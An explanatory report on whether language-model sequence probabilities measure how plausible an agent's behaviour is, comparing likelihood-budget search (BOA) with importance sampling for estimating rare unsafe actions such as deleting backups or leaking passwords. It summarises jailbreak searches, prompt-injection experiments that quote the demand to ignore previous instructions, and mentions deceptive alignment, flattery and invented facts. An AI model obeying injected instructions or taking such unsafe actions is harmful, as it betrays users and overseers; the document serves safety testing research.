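# Whether language model sequence probabilities measure how plausible an agent's behavior is

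## What a sequence probability is, and three meanings of "plausible"

A language model is a program that computes probabilities for text. Developers build AI agents on top of such models. An agent reads a request, writes commands to tools such as a file system or an email account, reads the results, and continues until the task is complete. Safety testers give agents staged tasks and look for harmful actions, such as deleting data or leaking a password. Because an agent can produce different text on every run, testers must decide which of its possible behaviors are realistic enough to count. One proposal is to use the model's own probabilities and ignore any behavior whose probability is too low. Whether this is sound depends on what those probabilities measure.

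### Tokens and the chain rule

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries or more. For any text so far, the model computes a score for every token that could come next. A function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities: it takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, so that the results are positive and add up to one. The probability of a whole text then follows from the chain rule:

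P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given the prompt and all the tokens before it. The product is the sequence probability.

Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a folder, and one possible output is the tool call delete_file(notes), which splits into five tokens. The calculation below uses invented numbers.

| Token | Probability given what precedes it | Log-probability (nats) |
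|---|---|---|
| delete | 0.20 | −1.609 |
| _file | 0.90 | −0.105 |
| ( | 0.99 | −0.010 |
| notes | 0.50 | −0.693 |
| ) | 0.98 | −0.020 |
| Whole call | 0.087 | −2.438 |

The agent would write exactly this call in about 9 runs out of 100. The right-hand column shows the natural logarithms, in units called nats. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, and software uses the sum because a product of many small numbers soon becomes too small to store accurately.

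The product shrinks as a text gets longer, even when each token is likely. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) calculates that if a model assigns a probability of 90% to every token, a 50-token text has a probability of about 0.5% and a 100-token text about 0.0027%.

A single pass of the text through the model gives all the token probabilities needed to compute a sequence probability, so no sampling is required. But this requires access to those probabilities, which commercial interfaces increasingly withhold, as the survey *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) notes.

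### How decoding strategies change the distribution

The model gives a probability for every possible next token, and a decoding strategy picks one. Unrestricted sampling draws each token with the probability the model gives it. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Temperature sampling divides the model's scores by a number T before the softmax, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. A T below 1 shifts probability toward the most probable tokens, and a T above 1 makes the probabilities more even. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

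For a toy vocabulary of four tokens, the strategies give these chances for the opening token of the tool call:

| Decoding strategy | read | list | delete | move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted sampling | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Top-k with k = 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p with p = 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 |

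The call delete_file(notes) occurs in 9 runs in 100 under unrestricted sampling, but never under greedy decoding or top-k sampling with k = 2. A sequence probability therefore depends on both the model and the decoding strategy. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case in which Llama 1 13B, an early Meta model, was given the start of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. Under top-k sampling with k = 40, the exact continuation from the book has a probability of 0.1431, or about one run in seven. Greedy decoding always produces a continuation that differs slightly from the book's, so a test that used only greedy decoding would miss the exact one.

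Deployed systems usually combine several of these rules. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2026) lists the defaults for the models tested: temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.9 for two Llama 3.1 models, and temperature 0.7, top-p 0.8 and top-k 20 for two Qwen2.5 models. Makers of closed products do not publish their defaults, according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026), and several frontier models now do not accept custom settings. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* warns that Anthropic's model silently ignores temperature, top-p and top-k. Outsiders can still run such a product many times and count what happens, but they cannot compute a sequence probability without the token probabilities and the settings.

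### The trajectory of an agent

An agent and its environment take turns. In the folder example, the agent might first write a command that lists the files, and the file system returns three names. The agent then writes delete_file(notes), the file system confirms the deletion, and the agent reports to the user. A run's trajectory is the full record of the agent's outputs and the environment's responses. A judge, which may be a person, a program or another model, then decides whether the trajectory is unsafe.

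The model gives probabilities only for its own tokens, so Lin and colleagues multiply those probabilities, each conditioned on everything that came before it, including text from the environment. They treat the environment's responses as fixed once the agent has made its tool calls. This is reasonable for a simulated file system, but less so for a website that changes hourly or a colleague who may not answer an email. In those cases, the product is the probability of the agent's outputs given how the environment responded. The probability of the whole trajectory would also include the probability of those responses, which the model does not supply.

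### Three meanings of "plausible"

Suppose a tester finds a trajectory in which an office agent, told to free up disk space, deletes the only backup of the payroll. Calling this plausible can mean that this agent does it reasonably often with this prompt, these tools and these decoding settings, a meaning we can call "agent frequency". When software draws each token in turn from the next-token distribution, the result is an exact draw from the distribution over whole sequences, as Aboulalaâ explains. The sequence probability, which is the product in the chain rule, is therefore the exact rate at which sampling yields that sequence, not an estimate of it. This rate applies only to the same sequence of tokens under the same settings. A trajectory that deletes the same backup with a differently worded command has its own probability.

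A tester may instead mean that a human employee, or some other real process, would be likely to act this way. The model's probability is only a prediction of that likelihood, learned from text. Developers first train a base model on a large body of text to lower its log loss, which is the average negative log-probability it assigns to real text. A model that fit perfectly would assign each passage a probability equal to the frequency with which people produce it. An actual model approximates those frequencies, and how well it does so (its calibration) has to be tested. Even a perfectly calibrated model would predict what people write, which differs from what they do. People tend to write about the new and unusual and leave out the obvious.

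Agent frequency and real-world likelihood can move in opposite directions. Developers turn base models into assistants and agents through further training, often using human ratings of their answers. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared base versions of two older model families, Llama 2 and OLMo, with versions trained on human feedback. The human-feedback versions were worse at predicting web pages, news stories and even chat data, and extra training on those texts did not close the gap. They were much better at predicting their own output, where the top token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models. An agent's probabilities can therefore be concentrated on the agent's own typical behavior and still be a poor guide to how others behave.

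The third meaning is that an informed observer who looks at the scenario and the actions finds them realistic. Psychologists measure this by asking people for ratings. In one data set used in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (Kauf, Lenci and colleagues, 2024), people rated how likely the event in each sentence was to occur in the real world, from 1 to 7. Log-probabilities track such ratings fairly well when two sentences differ only in what is being tested. Across six small models, the more plausible sentence had the higher probability in 93 to 97% of pairs such as a teacher buying a laptop and a laptop buying a teacher, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 71 to 82% when both versions were possible, as with a nanny tutoring a boy and a boy tutoring a nanny.

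Matching the pairs matters because a raw log-probability also reflects length, word frequency and how the text splits into tokens. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) explains that a sentence's probability depends both on how well formed it is and on how likely anyone is to express its message. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gave "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because Earth has only one moon and people seldom write about several. When sentences are not matched, their probabilities are a poor guide to which ones are grammatical.

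Word association can even lead a model to give an impossible event a higher probability than an unlikely one. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) tested 35 base models on pairs of sentences. One sentence described an impossible event using a related word, and the other described a possible but odd event using an unrelated word. For example, a brake giving a car a parking ticket is impossible, while an explorer giving it one is only strange. Every model gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half of the time. People's judgments of realism also include distinctions that a scale of likelihood can't capture, so they are not simply a rougher version of probability. In *Shades of Zero* (2025), participants could tell impossible events from inconceivable ones, yet rated both as about equally unlikely, near zero.

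### Entropy, the mode and the typical set

A small sequence probability does not mean an output is strange, even for agent frequency, where the number is exact. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time (an example Aboulalaâ also uses), the most probable sequence of 100 tosses, called the mode, is 100 heads. Its probability is 0.9 to the power of 100, or about 0.0027%, so it turns up roughly once in 38,000 attempts.

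A particular run with ten tails in specified places has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is about 3.5 billion times smaller than that of the all-heads run. But there are about 17 trillion ways to place ten tails among 100 tosses, and together they account for 13% of all runs. Runs with between 5 and 15 tails make up about 94%. Almost every run that occurs is therefore individually far less probable than the all-heads run, even though the all-heads run rarely occurs.

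Entropy expresses the same fact per toss. It is the average of minus the log-probability over the coin's own outcomes:

0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325 nats

A run with exactly ten tails has a log-probability of −0.325 per toss, which is the negative of the entropy. The typical set contains the sequences whose log-probability per toss, or per token, is close to this value, and nearly all long samples fall in it. The all-heads run, at −0.105 per toss, is too probable to be in the typical set, however long the run is.

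Tosses are independent, but each token in a text depends on the tokens before it. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, prove a version of the result that allows for this dependence. For a long text sampled from a language model, the negative log-probability per token approaches the average entropy of the next-token distributions along that text. The proof assumes only that the nonzero token probabilities stay above some fixed positive number, so the statistics of the text can change from beginning to end. The average can differ between texts, so a run full of predictable file paths may have a different typical value from a run of free prose.

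### Why testers need a rule of inclusion

The softmax gives every token in the vocabulary a probability above zero, so almost any text is possible under unrestricted sampling, including a working command to wipe a disk in the middle of a recipe. If a tester asks only whether an agent could ever take some harmful action, the answer is nearly always yes, for careful and careless agents alike. Top-k and top-p sampling remove many sequences, but far too few to make the question informative. With k = 20, about 10¹³⁰ texts of 100 tokens are still possible.

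Looking only at common outputs would also be inadequate. Lin and colleagues point out that developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so the remaining unsafe actions tend to be rare, and that many of an agent's actions cannot be undone. Rare actions add up over many runs. An agent that deletes the wrong database in one run out of 10,000 will do so about 100 times in a million runs.

Researchers who study memorized text also have to choose a probability cutoff. In their 2025 work on books, Cooper and colleagues count a 50-token passage as extractable from a model only if its probability is at least 0.1%, which corresponds to an average of about 87% per token. They liken anything far below that to "a monkey at the typewriter". They chose this cutoff to avoid false positives in a scientific claim, and they add that copyright law may need a different one. For agents, Lin and colleagues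 use a likelihood budget, which excludes every trajectory whose probability falls below a chosen fraction of a baseline for its length.

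## The case for counting only what the model gives enough probability

Most safety tests of agents run each task once with greedy decoding, or a few times with sampling, and report how often a judge found the result safe. Lin and colleagues object that this confuses what an agent happened to do in a test with what it could do once deployed. They propose searching all the trajectories above a stated likelihood and reporting what share of those trajectories' combined probability belongs to safe ones.

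Lin, Suri and colleagues developed the idea in two 2026 papers. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* examines single replies to harmful requests, looking for jailbreaks, which are replies that comply when the model should refuse. Their agent paper extends the method to agents that use tools over several turns. Both papers use a search program called BOA.

### Why greedy runs and small samples miss rare actions

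Companies rarely deploy agents with greedy decoding, so a greedy test covers only one trajectory, which users may seldom see. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026) studies a small model that plans manufacturing steps. The model scored 100% on its test set but still gave some probability to plans that broke the rules. Sampling could produce these plans, which greedy decoding had hidden.

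A few samples are better than one greedy run, but only slightly when the action is rare. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimates that a single run misclassifies 7.6% of prompts, and recommends at least ten runs for deployment decisions. Ten runs will usually reveal a model that switches between refusing and complying. But if an agent leaks a password in one run out of 1,000, ten runs have a 99% chance of missing it. A tester needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

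In a conference talk on the single-response paper, Lin and colleagues show a model repeatedly refusing a request about a toxic chemical until sample 1,431 contains the instructions. They conclude that no finite number of samples can establish safety. That is true if safety means the behavior never occurs, but 3,000 runs without a leak would be good evidence that the leak rate is below about 0.1%. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025) also argue in *LLM Jailbreak Oracle*, the first version of the same paper, that the number of samples needed grows with the length of the response and the number of possible responses. This is too strong, because the number of runs needed to observe a behavior depends on how often it occurs, not on how many ways it can be worded.

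The better argument for searching is efficiency. Random runs mostly repeat the agent's ordinary behavior, so a tester has to go through thousands of uninteresting runs to see a rare action. A search can skip those runs and go directly to branches that look dangerous. It gives the tester a concrete example and can also compute that example's probability.

A search needs a limit, since a model gives almost every text some probability. Lee and Mengshoel (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, faced a similar problem in aviation when they looked for the most likely ways a prototype collision-avoidance system could let two simulated aircraft come dangerously close. They argued that safety validation should identify the most likely failures as well as determine whether failures can occur. A likelihood budget goes further by discarding every failure whose probability is below a threshold.

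### How the cutoff adjusts for length

The simplest cutoff, a fixed probability such as one in a million, would favor short responses because sequence probabilities shrink with length. It would exclude a 200-token response whose tokens each have a probability of 90%, but admit a 10-token response whose tokens each have a probability of 26%. A cutoff low enough to admit ordinary long responses would also admit very strange short ones.

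Lin and colleagues therefore compare each response with a baseline for its length. The baseline, Lₙ, is the expected probability of the first n tokens of a response, when the response comes from the model itself and is at least n tokens long:

Lₙ = E[P(r₁, …, rₙ)]

To estimate it, a tester samples many responses, discards those shorter than n tokens, computes the probability of the first n tokens of each remaining one, and takes the average. This is an average of probabilities, not of log-probabilities, so a few very probable openings can dominate it. The tester then chooses a fraction ε (epsilon), and the cutoff for a response of n tokens is

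τ(n) = ε × Lₙ

Suppose L₁₀₀ is 10⁻⁹ and the tester sets ε to 10⁻⁴. A 100-token response is then within budget if its probability is at least 10⁻¹³. The single-response paper uses this value of ε and explains it as covering jailbreaks that may appear once in 10,000 generations. That explanation doesn't match the formula, because a response exactly at the cutoff in this example would appear once in ten trillion generations. ε sets how improbable a response may be relative to the baseline Lₙ, so it equals a rate of occurrence only if Lₙ is 1.

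The search looks for a response that is probable enough to meet the cutoff and that the judge classifies as a jailbreak. It can find one, finish without finding one, or run out of time.

### The safety score

For agents, Lin and colleagues want a graded answer. They define the set of trajectories within budget as all those whose probability is at least τ(n), where n is the number of tokens in the trajectory. The safety score is

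S = (total probability of the safe trajectories within budget) ÷ (total probability of all trajectories within budget)

A score of 1 means every trajectory within budget is safe, and a score of 0 means every one is unsafe. The following example uses invented numbers for an office agent that has to free up disk space.

| Trajectory | Probability | Cutoff for its length | Judge's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
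| Deletes temporary files | 0.030 | 0.0001 | Safe |
| Asks the user what to delete | 0.015 | 0.0002 | Safe |
| Deletes the payroll backup | 0.005 | 0.0001 | Unsafe |
| Checks the backup's size, then deletes it | 0.00002 | 0.00005 | Unsafe |

The last trajectory is below its cutoff and does not count. If the other three are the only ones within budget, the score is 0.045 ÷ 0.050, or 0.90. But those three make up only 5% of the agent's runs, so the score matches the agent's overall rate of safe behavior only if the excluded 95% are safe equally often. The agent paper's abstract calls the score the probability that the agent stays safe, but the paper defines it more narrowly, as the probability of staying safe given that the trajectory is within budget.

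A search can report how much probability it left out, which a single safety score of 0.90 would not show. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) also explores a model's responses in order of probability, down to a fixed tolerance, but it reports a range. The lower end counts only the responses confirmed as safe, and the upper end adds everything still unresolved. In a test of toxic language, the average range for one small model, Qwen3-4B, ran from 0.68 to 0.91. Across five models, between about 0.22 and 0.39 of the probability stayed unresolved, even though the responses were at most 32 tokens long.

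### Results for single responses

Lin and colleagues ran BOA on 128 harmful requests with eight open models, with a limit of ten minutes per request and ε set to 10⁻⁴. It found jailbreaks for 95.3% of the requests with Vicuna 1.5, an older model, and for 7.0% with Llama 2 7B. It found none for a model hardened by latent adversarial training, a defense that disturbs the model's internal states during training. The cutoff therefore makes it possible to distinguish between models, nearly all of which would fail a test of whether they could ever comply.

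The search, BOA, also found jailbreaks for more requests than random sampling that could process the same number of tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B, sampling found jailbreaks for 11.7% of the requests and BOA for 24.2%. The advantage was smaller for Llama 3.1 70B (10.9% and 13.3%) and Gemma 3 4B (32.0% and 34.4%). Greedy decoding did worse than BOA on requests that an attacker had reworded to get past the model's training. With one such attack on Qwen 3, greedy decoding produced a jailbreak for 13.3% of the requests, while BOA found one for 46.9%. So the claim that ordinary tests miss unsafe responses is well supported, although a larger random sample would have closed much of the gap for some models.

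How vulnerable a model looks depends on ε. Of 128 requests to Llama 3.1 8B, BOA found jailbreaks for 16 (12.5%) with ε at 1, 31 (24.2%) at 10⁻⁴ and 40 (31.3%) at 10⁻⁸. Even at ε = 1, where a jailbreak has to be at least as probable as the baseline, BOA found some, so not all the danger is in rare responses. But another 24 requests went from apparently safe to unsafe as the tester lowered ε, and nothing in the model determines what ε should be. A percentage reported without its ε is therefore incomplete.

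The searches that found nothing are harder to interpret, because many did not finish. The search timed out on 89 of the 128 requests (69.5%) for Llama 3.1 8B and 53 (41.4%) for Llama 3.1 70B. It finished without finding a jailbreak on only 8 requests for the 8B model, compared with 58 for the 70B model. Within ten minutes, the search reached a depth of about 23 tokens for the smaller model and 17 for the larger one. That is about as long as a typical refusal, but much shorter than most harmful answers.

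### Results for agents

For the agent paper, Lin and colleagues took tasks from Agent-SafetyBench, an existing set of staged tasks for agents. They first ran four models on the full set with greedy decoding and removed tasks whose results the judge could not label reliably. From the rest, they drew tasks that all four models had passed, tasks that all four had failed, and tasks with mixed results. The paper reports 72 prompts, but it describes drawing six from each of eight risk categories, which would give 48.

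Qwen2.5 32B and Llama 3.1 70B had the highest mean safety scores, at 0.53 and 0.52. On the mixed tasks, Qwen2.5 32B scored 0.55 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.18. The task set was deliberately balanced among passed, failed and mixed tasks, so the mean scores don't estimate how these agents behave on everyday work.

BOA found unsafe trajectories on some tasks that models had passed under greedy decoding, so a conventional test would have missed them. Even Llama 3.1 70B had a mean score of 0.88 on the tasks that all four models had passed. The paper says that BOA also finds trajectories that sampled evaluations miss, but it compares BOA only with one greedy run per task. The evidence on sampling comes from the single-response paper.

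A graded score also allows finer comparisons of defenses and attacks. The researchers tested seven prompt injections, malicious instructions planted in material that the agent reads, such as a tool's output. One defense told the agent to distrust instructions from outside, and another, the "sandwich" defense, added general safety reminders. The researchers also tried the attacks without their opening demand that the agent ignore all previous instructions.

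| Model | No defense | Explicit defense | Sandwich defense | No defense, opening demand removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.396 | 0.825 | 0.327 | 0.176 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.423 | 0.925 | 0.909 | 0.086 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.803 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.639 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.812 | 0.939 | 0.876 | 0.679 |

The explicit defense helped every model, while the sandwich defense slightly lowered the score of the smallest one. Removing the opening demand made the attack more effective against all four, perhaps because models have learned to associate that phrase with attacks. With only seven attacks, the small differences may be noise, but a change from 0.423 to 0.925 is probably too large to be noise.

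### Where the experiments depart from the definitions

The experiments depart from the definitions in several places, so these scores do not measure the defined quantity. The baseline Lₙ is specific to each prompt, but in the single-response experiments Lin and colleagues estimated it from a random selection of harmless prompts and applied it to harmful ones. If a model refuses harmful requests in much the same words every time, its true baseline for those requests is higher. The harmless baseline then sets the cutoff too low and admits responses that the definition would exclude. The agent paper reports neither its value of ε nor how it estimated Lₙ, so readers can't tell how improbable a trajectory had to be before the search dropped it.

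The agent paper also describes two different rules for dropping branches. In the paper's text, the search drops a branch when its cumulative probability falls below ε × Lₙ. The published algorithm instead compares the weight of each piece of text with ε alone. Between turns, it samples a fixed number of continuations, divides each one's probability by the sum, and keeps those whose share is at least ε. If it samples two continuations with probabilities of 10⁻³⁰ and 3 × 10⁻³⁰, their shares are 25% and 75%, so both survive at any ε up to 0.25, even if Lₙ is billions of times larger than either probability. Under this rule, a continuation's survival depends on which others the program sampled with it.

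Tool calls with errors raise another problem. If an agent writes a command that the software cannot run, Lin and colleagues count that path as safe because the command never reaches the environment. This records harm accurately, but it gives an agent that tries to delete a database and gets the syntax wrong the same credit as one that declines. They acknowledge that this could inflate the scores of weaker models, but note that Llama 3.1 8B benefits most and still scores lowest, so the ranking in their study does not change. The inflation could still change the order of two models with similar scores.

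The most serious mismatch is in how the score is calculated. The definition and the description of the algorithm both weight each trajectory by its probability, but the evaluation section describes the reported score as the fraction of explored trajectories that the judge labels safe. These two scores can differ widely because BOA is designed to steer its search toward branches that look unsafe. For example, if it explores ten safe trajectories with a combined probability of 0.099 and ten unsafe ones with a combined probability of 0.001, the weighted score is 0.99 and the plain fraction is 0.50. If the published figures are plain fractions, a score of 0.53 partly reflects how strongly the search favored unsafe-looking branches.

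The amount of searching also varied widely. BOA generated about 92,900 tokens per prompt for Llama 3.1 8B, largely because that model kept making invalid tool calls and retrying. It generated only about 1,100 for Llama 3.1 70B, and a single turn in these tasks often takes hundreds of tokens. The 70B model's score of 0.52 therefore comes from a small search, and its 0.01 difference from Qwen2.5 32B means little.

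### What a search can prove

Lin and colleagues describe BOA as a tool for falsification, not a formal verifier of safety. A jailbreak that it finds proves, at least by the judge's standard, that the model can produce one with probability above the cutoff. A search that runs out of time without finding one gives what their conference poster calls "coverage, not safety", since it proves nothing about the responses it did not reach.

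The positive results can support a stronger statement than the safety score does. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) shows that the summed probability of the distinct harmful outputs a search has found never exceeds the true rate of harmful output. If a search finds unsafe trajectories with a combined probability of 0.001, the agent behaves unsafely in at least one run out of 1,000, on average. This bound requires no baseline or cutoff, and it holds however the search chose its branches and however much it left unexplored.

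The single-response paper suggests that organizations could use BOA before deployment to prove that no jailbreak exists above a probability of, say, 10⁻⁶ for a given set of prompts. Such a proof requires a completed search. At its own cutoff and with ten minutes per request, BOA finished its search without finding a jailbreak on only 8 of 128 requests to Llama 3.1 8B. More computing power would raise that number, but the number of branches grows exponentially with length, and an agent's trajectory can be many times longer than a refusal.

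## The case for measuring how often a behavior occurs

The combined probability of the unsafe outputs that a search has found is only a minimum for the rate of unsafe behavior. The true rate may be much higher, because an agent can carry out one harmful action through a vast number of different texts, most of which no search will reach. Some researchers therefore estimate the whole rate, weighting each sequence by its probability under the model instead of excluding improbable ones.

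### A rate in place of a cutoff

The quantity they want is the behavior probability, μ:

μ = Σ P(y) × h(y)

How often an agent shows a behavior with one prompt and one set of decoding settings is the sum of P(y)h(y) over every output y that the agent could produce. P(y) is the output's sequence probability, and h(y) is 1 if a judge classifies the output as the behavior and 0 if not.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues argue in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) that the safe deployment of agents depends on how often a catastrophic action might happen, not on whether it can. Testers still have to decide what rate is acceptable, but they can base that decision on the expected number of runs and the damage each failure would do. A rate of one in a million runs might be acceptable for misfiling an email but not for deleting a backup. A likelihood budget doesn't account for this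 difference, because its cutoff depends only on a sequence's length.

The simplest way to estimate μ is to run the agent N times and divide the number of unsafe runs by N. The relative error, which is the standard error as a fraction of μ, is

√((1 − μ) ÷ (N × μ))

If μ is 1 in 10,000, estimating it with a relative error of 10% takes about a million runs, and the behavior would appear in about 100 of them. The number of runs needed is inversely proportional to μ. *SCARCE* (2026) gives a figure of about 10⁷ runs for a rate of 10⁻⁵, and Yang and colleagues give about 10¹¹ for a rate of 10⁻⁹.

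The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, studied a simplified version of the problem in *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*. A model reads a randomly drawn prompt and outputs its most probable token, and the task is to estimate how often that token is a particular rare one. In this setup the prompt determines the output, whereas a tester of agents usually fixes the prompt and lets the output vary. ARC hoped that such estimates could help with worst-case behavior, including deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing other goals. The methods it compared included importance sampling, which later researchers applied to whole responses.

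### How importance sampling works

Importance sampling draws outputs from a proposal distribution Q, which shows the behavior more often than the agent does, and then corrects for the difference. Multiplying and dividing each term of the sum by Q(y) leaves the total unchanged:

μ = Σ Q(y) × [P(y) ÷ Q(y)] × h(y)

In this form, μ is the average of [P(y) ÷ Q(y)] × h(y) over outputs drawn from Q. The ratio w(y) = P(y) ÷ Q(y) is the importance weight. If the proposal produces some output 1,000 times as often as the agent does, that output has a weight of 1/1,000. The tester draws N outputs from Q, has the judge classify them, and computes

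μ̂ = (1/N) × Σ w(yᵢ) × h(yᵢ)

This estimate is unbiased for any N, because each term has an expected value of μ. Any single estimate can still be far off.

The proof requires shared support: Q must give some probability to every unsafe output the agent can produce. If Q gives some of these outputs zero probability, the tester will never draw them, and the estimate will on average be too low by their combined probability under P. This can happen when Q uses top-k or top-p sampling. The tester also has to compute P with the agent's own decoding settings, or the result will be the rate for a different system.

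The ideal proposal is

Q*(y) = P(y) × h(y) ÷ μ

The ideal proposal distribution for importance sampling produces only unsafe outputs, in the same relative proportions as the agent. Every weight then equals μ, the probability that the agent produces an unsafe output, so a single draw gives μ exactly. Nobody can build this proposal directly, because its formula contains the unknown μ, but a practical proposal can approximate it.

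Suppose again that μ is 1 in 10,000, and that a proposal shows the behavior in half of its outputs, with the different unsafe outputs in the same proportions as the agent produces them. Every unsafe output then has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002. Out of 100 draws, the tester would expect 50 to be unsafe, which gives an estimate of 50 × 0.0002 ÷ 100 = 0.0001. The estimate varies only with the number of unsafe draws, so 100 draws give a relative error of 10%. Plain sampling needs about a million draws to reach the same relative error.

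### What makes a proposal trustworthy

A proposal that shows the behavior often can still give poor estimates if it shows the wrong versions of it. Yang and colleagues split the error into two parts, and their result can be written as

(relative error)² = [(1 − r) + D] ÷ (N × r)

Here r is the rate at which the proposal shows the behavior, and D measures how far the proposal's mix of unsafe outputs departs from the agent's. D is zero when the two mixes match and has no upper limit.

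A hypothetical agent deletes a backup with command A in 2 of 100,000 runs and with command B in 8 of 100,000. The table compares three invented proposals, each of which deletes the backup in half of its runs.

| Proposal | Rate of A | Rate of B | Weight of A | Weight of B | Draws for 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the agent's mix | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 100 |
| Favors A | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.00005 | 0.0008 | 550 |
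| Almost never uses B | 0.4999 | 0.0001 | 0.00004 | 0.8 | about 640,000 |

The proposal that almost never uses B needs nearly as many draws as plain sampling, and stopping early gives a misleading estimate. With 1,000 draws, B has a 90% chance of never appearing, in which case the estimate is about 0.00002, a fifth of the true rate. If B appears once, the estimate is about 0.0008, eight times the true rate. The method is still unbiased, because a few large overestimates balance many underestimates, but a tester who computes only one estimate will probably conclude that the agent is safer than it is.

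Longer sequences make the problem worse because each weight is a product of one ratio per token. Suppose the logarithm of each ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, so that the two models typically differ by about 10% at each token. For sequences of 100 tokens, 1,000 draws give about as much information as 370 equally weighted ones. For sequences of 1,000 tokens, a million draws give only about as much information as 45 equally weighted ones. A proposal for an agent's whole run therefore has to match the agent very closely or differ from it in only a few places.

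Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use less-safe versions of a model as proposals and mix in the original model, the target, to limit the mismatch. At each token, the mixed proposal's probabilities are α times the target's plus (1 − α) times the less-safe version's. The mixed proposal can therefore produce any response the target can, and the ratio of target to proposal probability for any one token can't exceed 1/α. But with α at 0.5, the limit for a 100-token response is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, so mixing alone does little to control the ratio for long responses.

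Their other technique is to switch to sampling from the target itself after a chosen number of tokens, so every later ratio is 1. Switching after 20 tokens, again with α at 0.5, lowers the limit to 2²⁰, or about a million, however long the response becomes. This suits refusals, which a model usually begins in its first few words. It would help much less with an agent that makes its first dangerous choice on the fifteenth step, long after the switch.

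A tester can also choose a model for each whole run, using the target with probability α and the less-safe version otherwise. If Q is computed as the combined probability of an output under both options, no weight can exceed 1/α, however long the output is. With α at 0.1, the tester never needs more than about ten times as many runs as plain sampling would, but a tenth of the runs go to the target, where the behavior rarely appears.

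The usual warning sign of a bad proposal is a low effective sample size, which is roughly the number of equally weighted draws that would give the same precision:

(Σ wᵢ)² ÷ Σ wᵢ²

In the backup example, suppose that 1,000 draws from the worst proposal include about 500 deletions, one of which uses command B. The effective sample size of those deletions is about 1 because B's weight is far larger than all the others combined, so the tester would know not to trust the estimate. But if B never appears, all 500 weights are equal and the effective sample size is 500, the maximum possible. Yang and colleagues warn that the observed weights provide no guarantee about unsafe paths that the proposal has not produced. Since a high effective sample size doesn't rule out a failure, a careful tester would also compare proposals built in different ways.

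A proposal can also fail to produce the behavior at all, which makes the estimate zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that this often happened in ARC's setting when importance sampling was used to search for prompts that trigger the rarest tokens. Such a zero means only that the search failed, but readers of a safety report could mistake it for the best possible result.

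### Results on harmful requests

Angell and colleagues first measured how much a single answer can miss. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, an existing test set, without any jailbreak. For each request, they compared one greedy answer with 10,000 answers sampled at temperature 1. A small model trained for the task judged how harmful each answer was.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
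|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4 look almost equally safe in the greedy test, but with repeated sampling, Llama gave a harmful answer on nearly three times as many requests as Phi-4. Judge errors could explain part of the increase. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 at random, about 63% of requests will have an answer flagged as harmful even if the model never complies. But the Olmo 3 result implies that, if the judge errs equally often on every model, its mistakes can account for at most 17.9% of requests, far below the 74.0% for Llama 3.1 8B.

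Angell and colleagues then used importance sampling to estimate the rate for each request. They made the less-safe versions by shifting a model's internal activity as it ran, without retraining it. A stronger shift makes harmful answers more common but also moves the proposal further from the target. Using a tenth of the requests, they searched for the combination of shift, mixing and handover that came closest to the ideal proposal, then used it for every request. For each model, this proposal gave a lower error than the others they compared.

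With 1,000 draws per request, most estimates agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples. Angell and colleagues report matching plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and estimating rates of around 10⁻⁴ with only 500 samples. The method also worked on 20 leading questions that might prompt a model to flatter the user, and on another 20 that might prompt it to invent facts. It was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for rarer behaviors.

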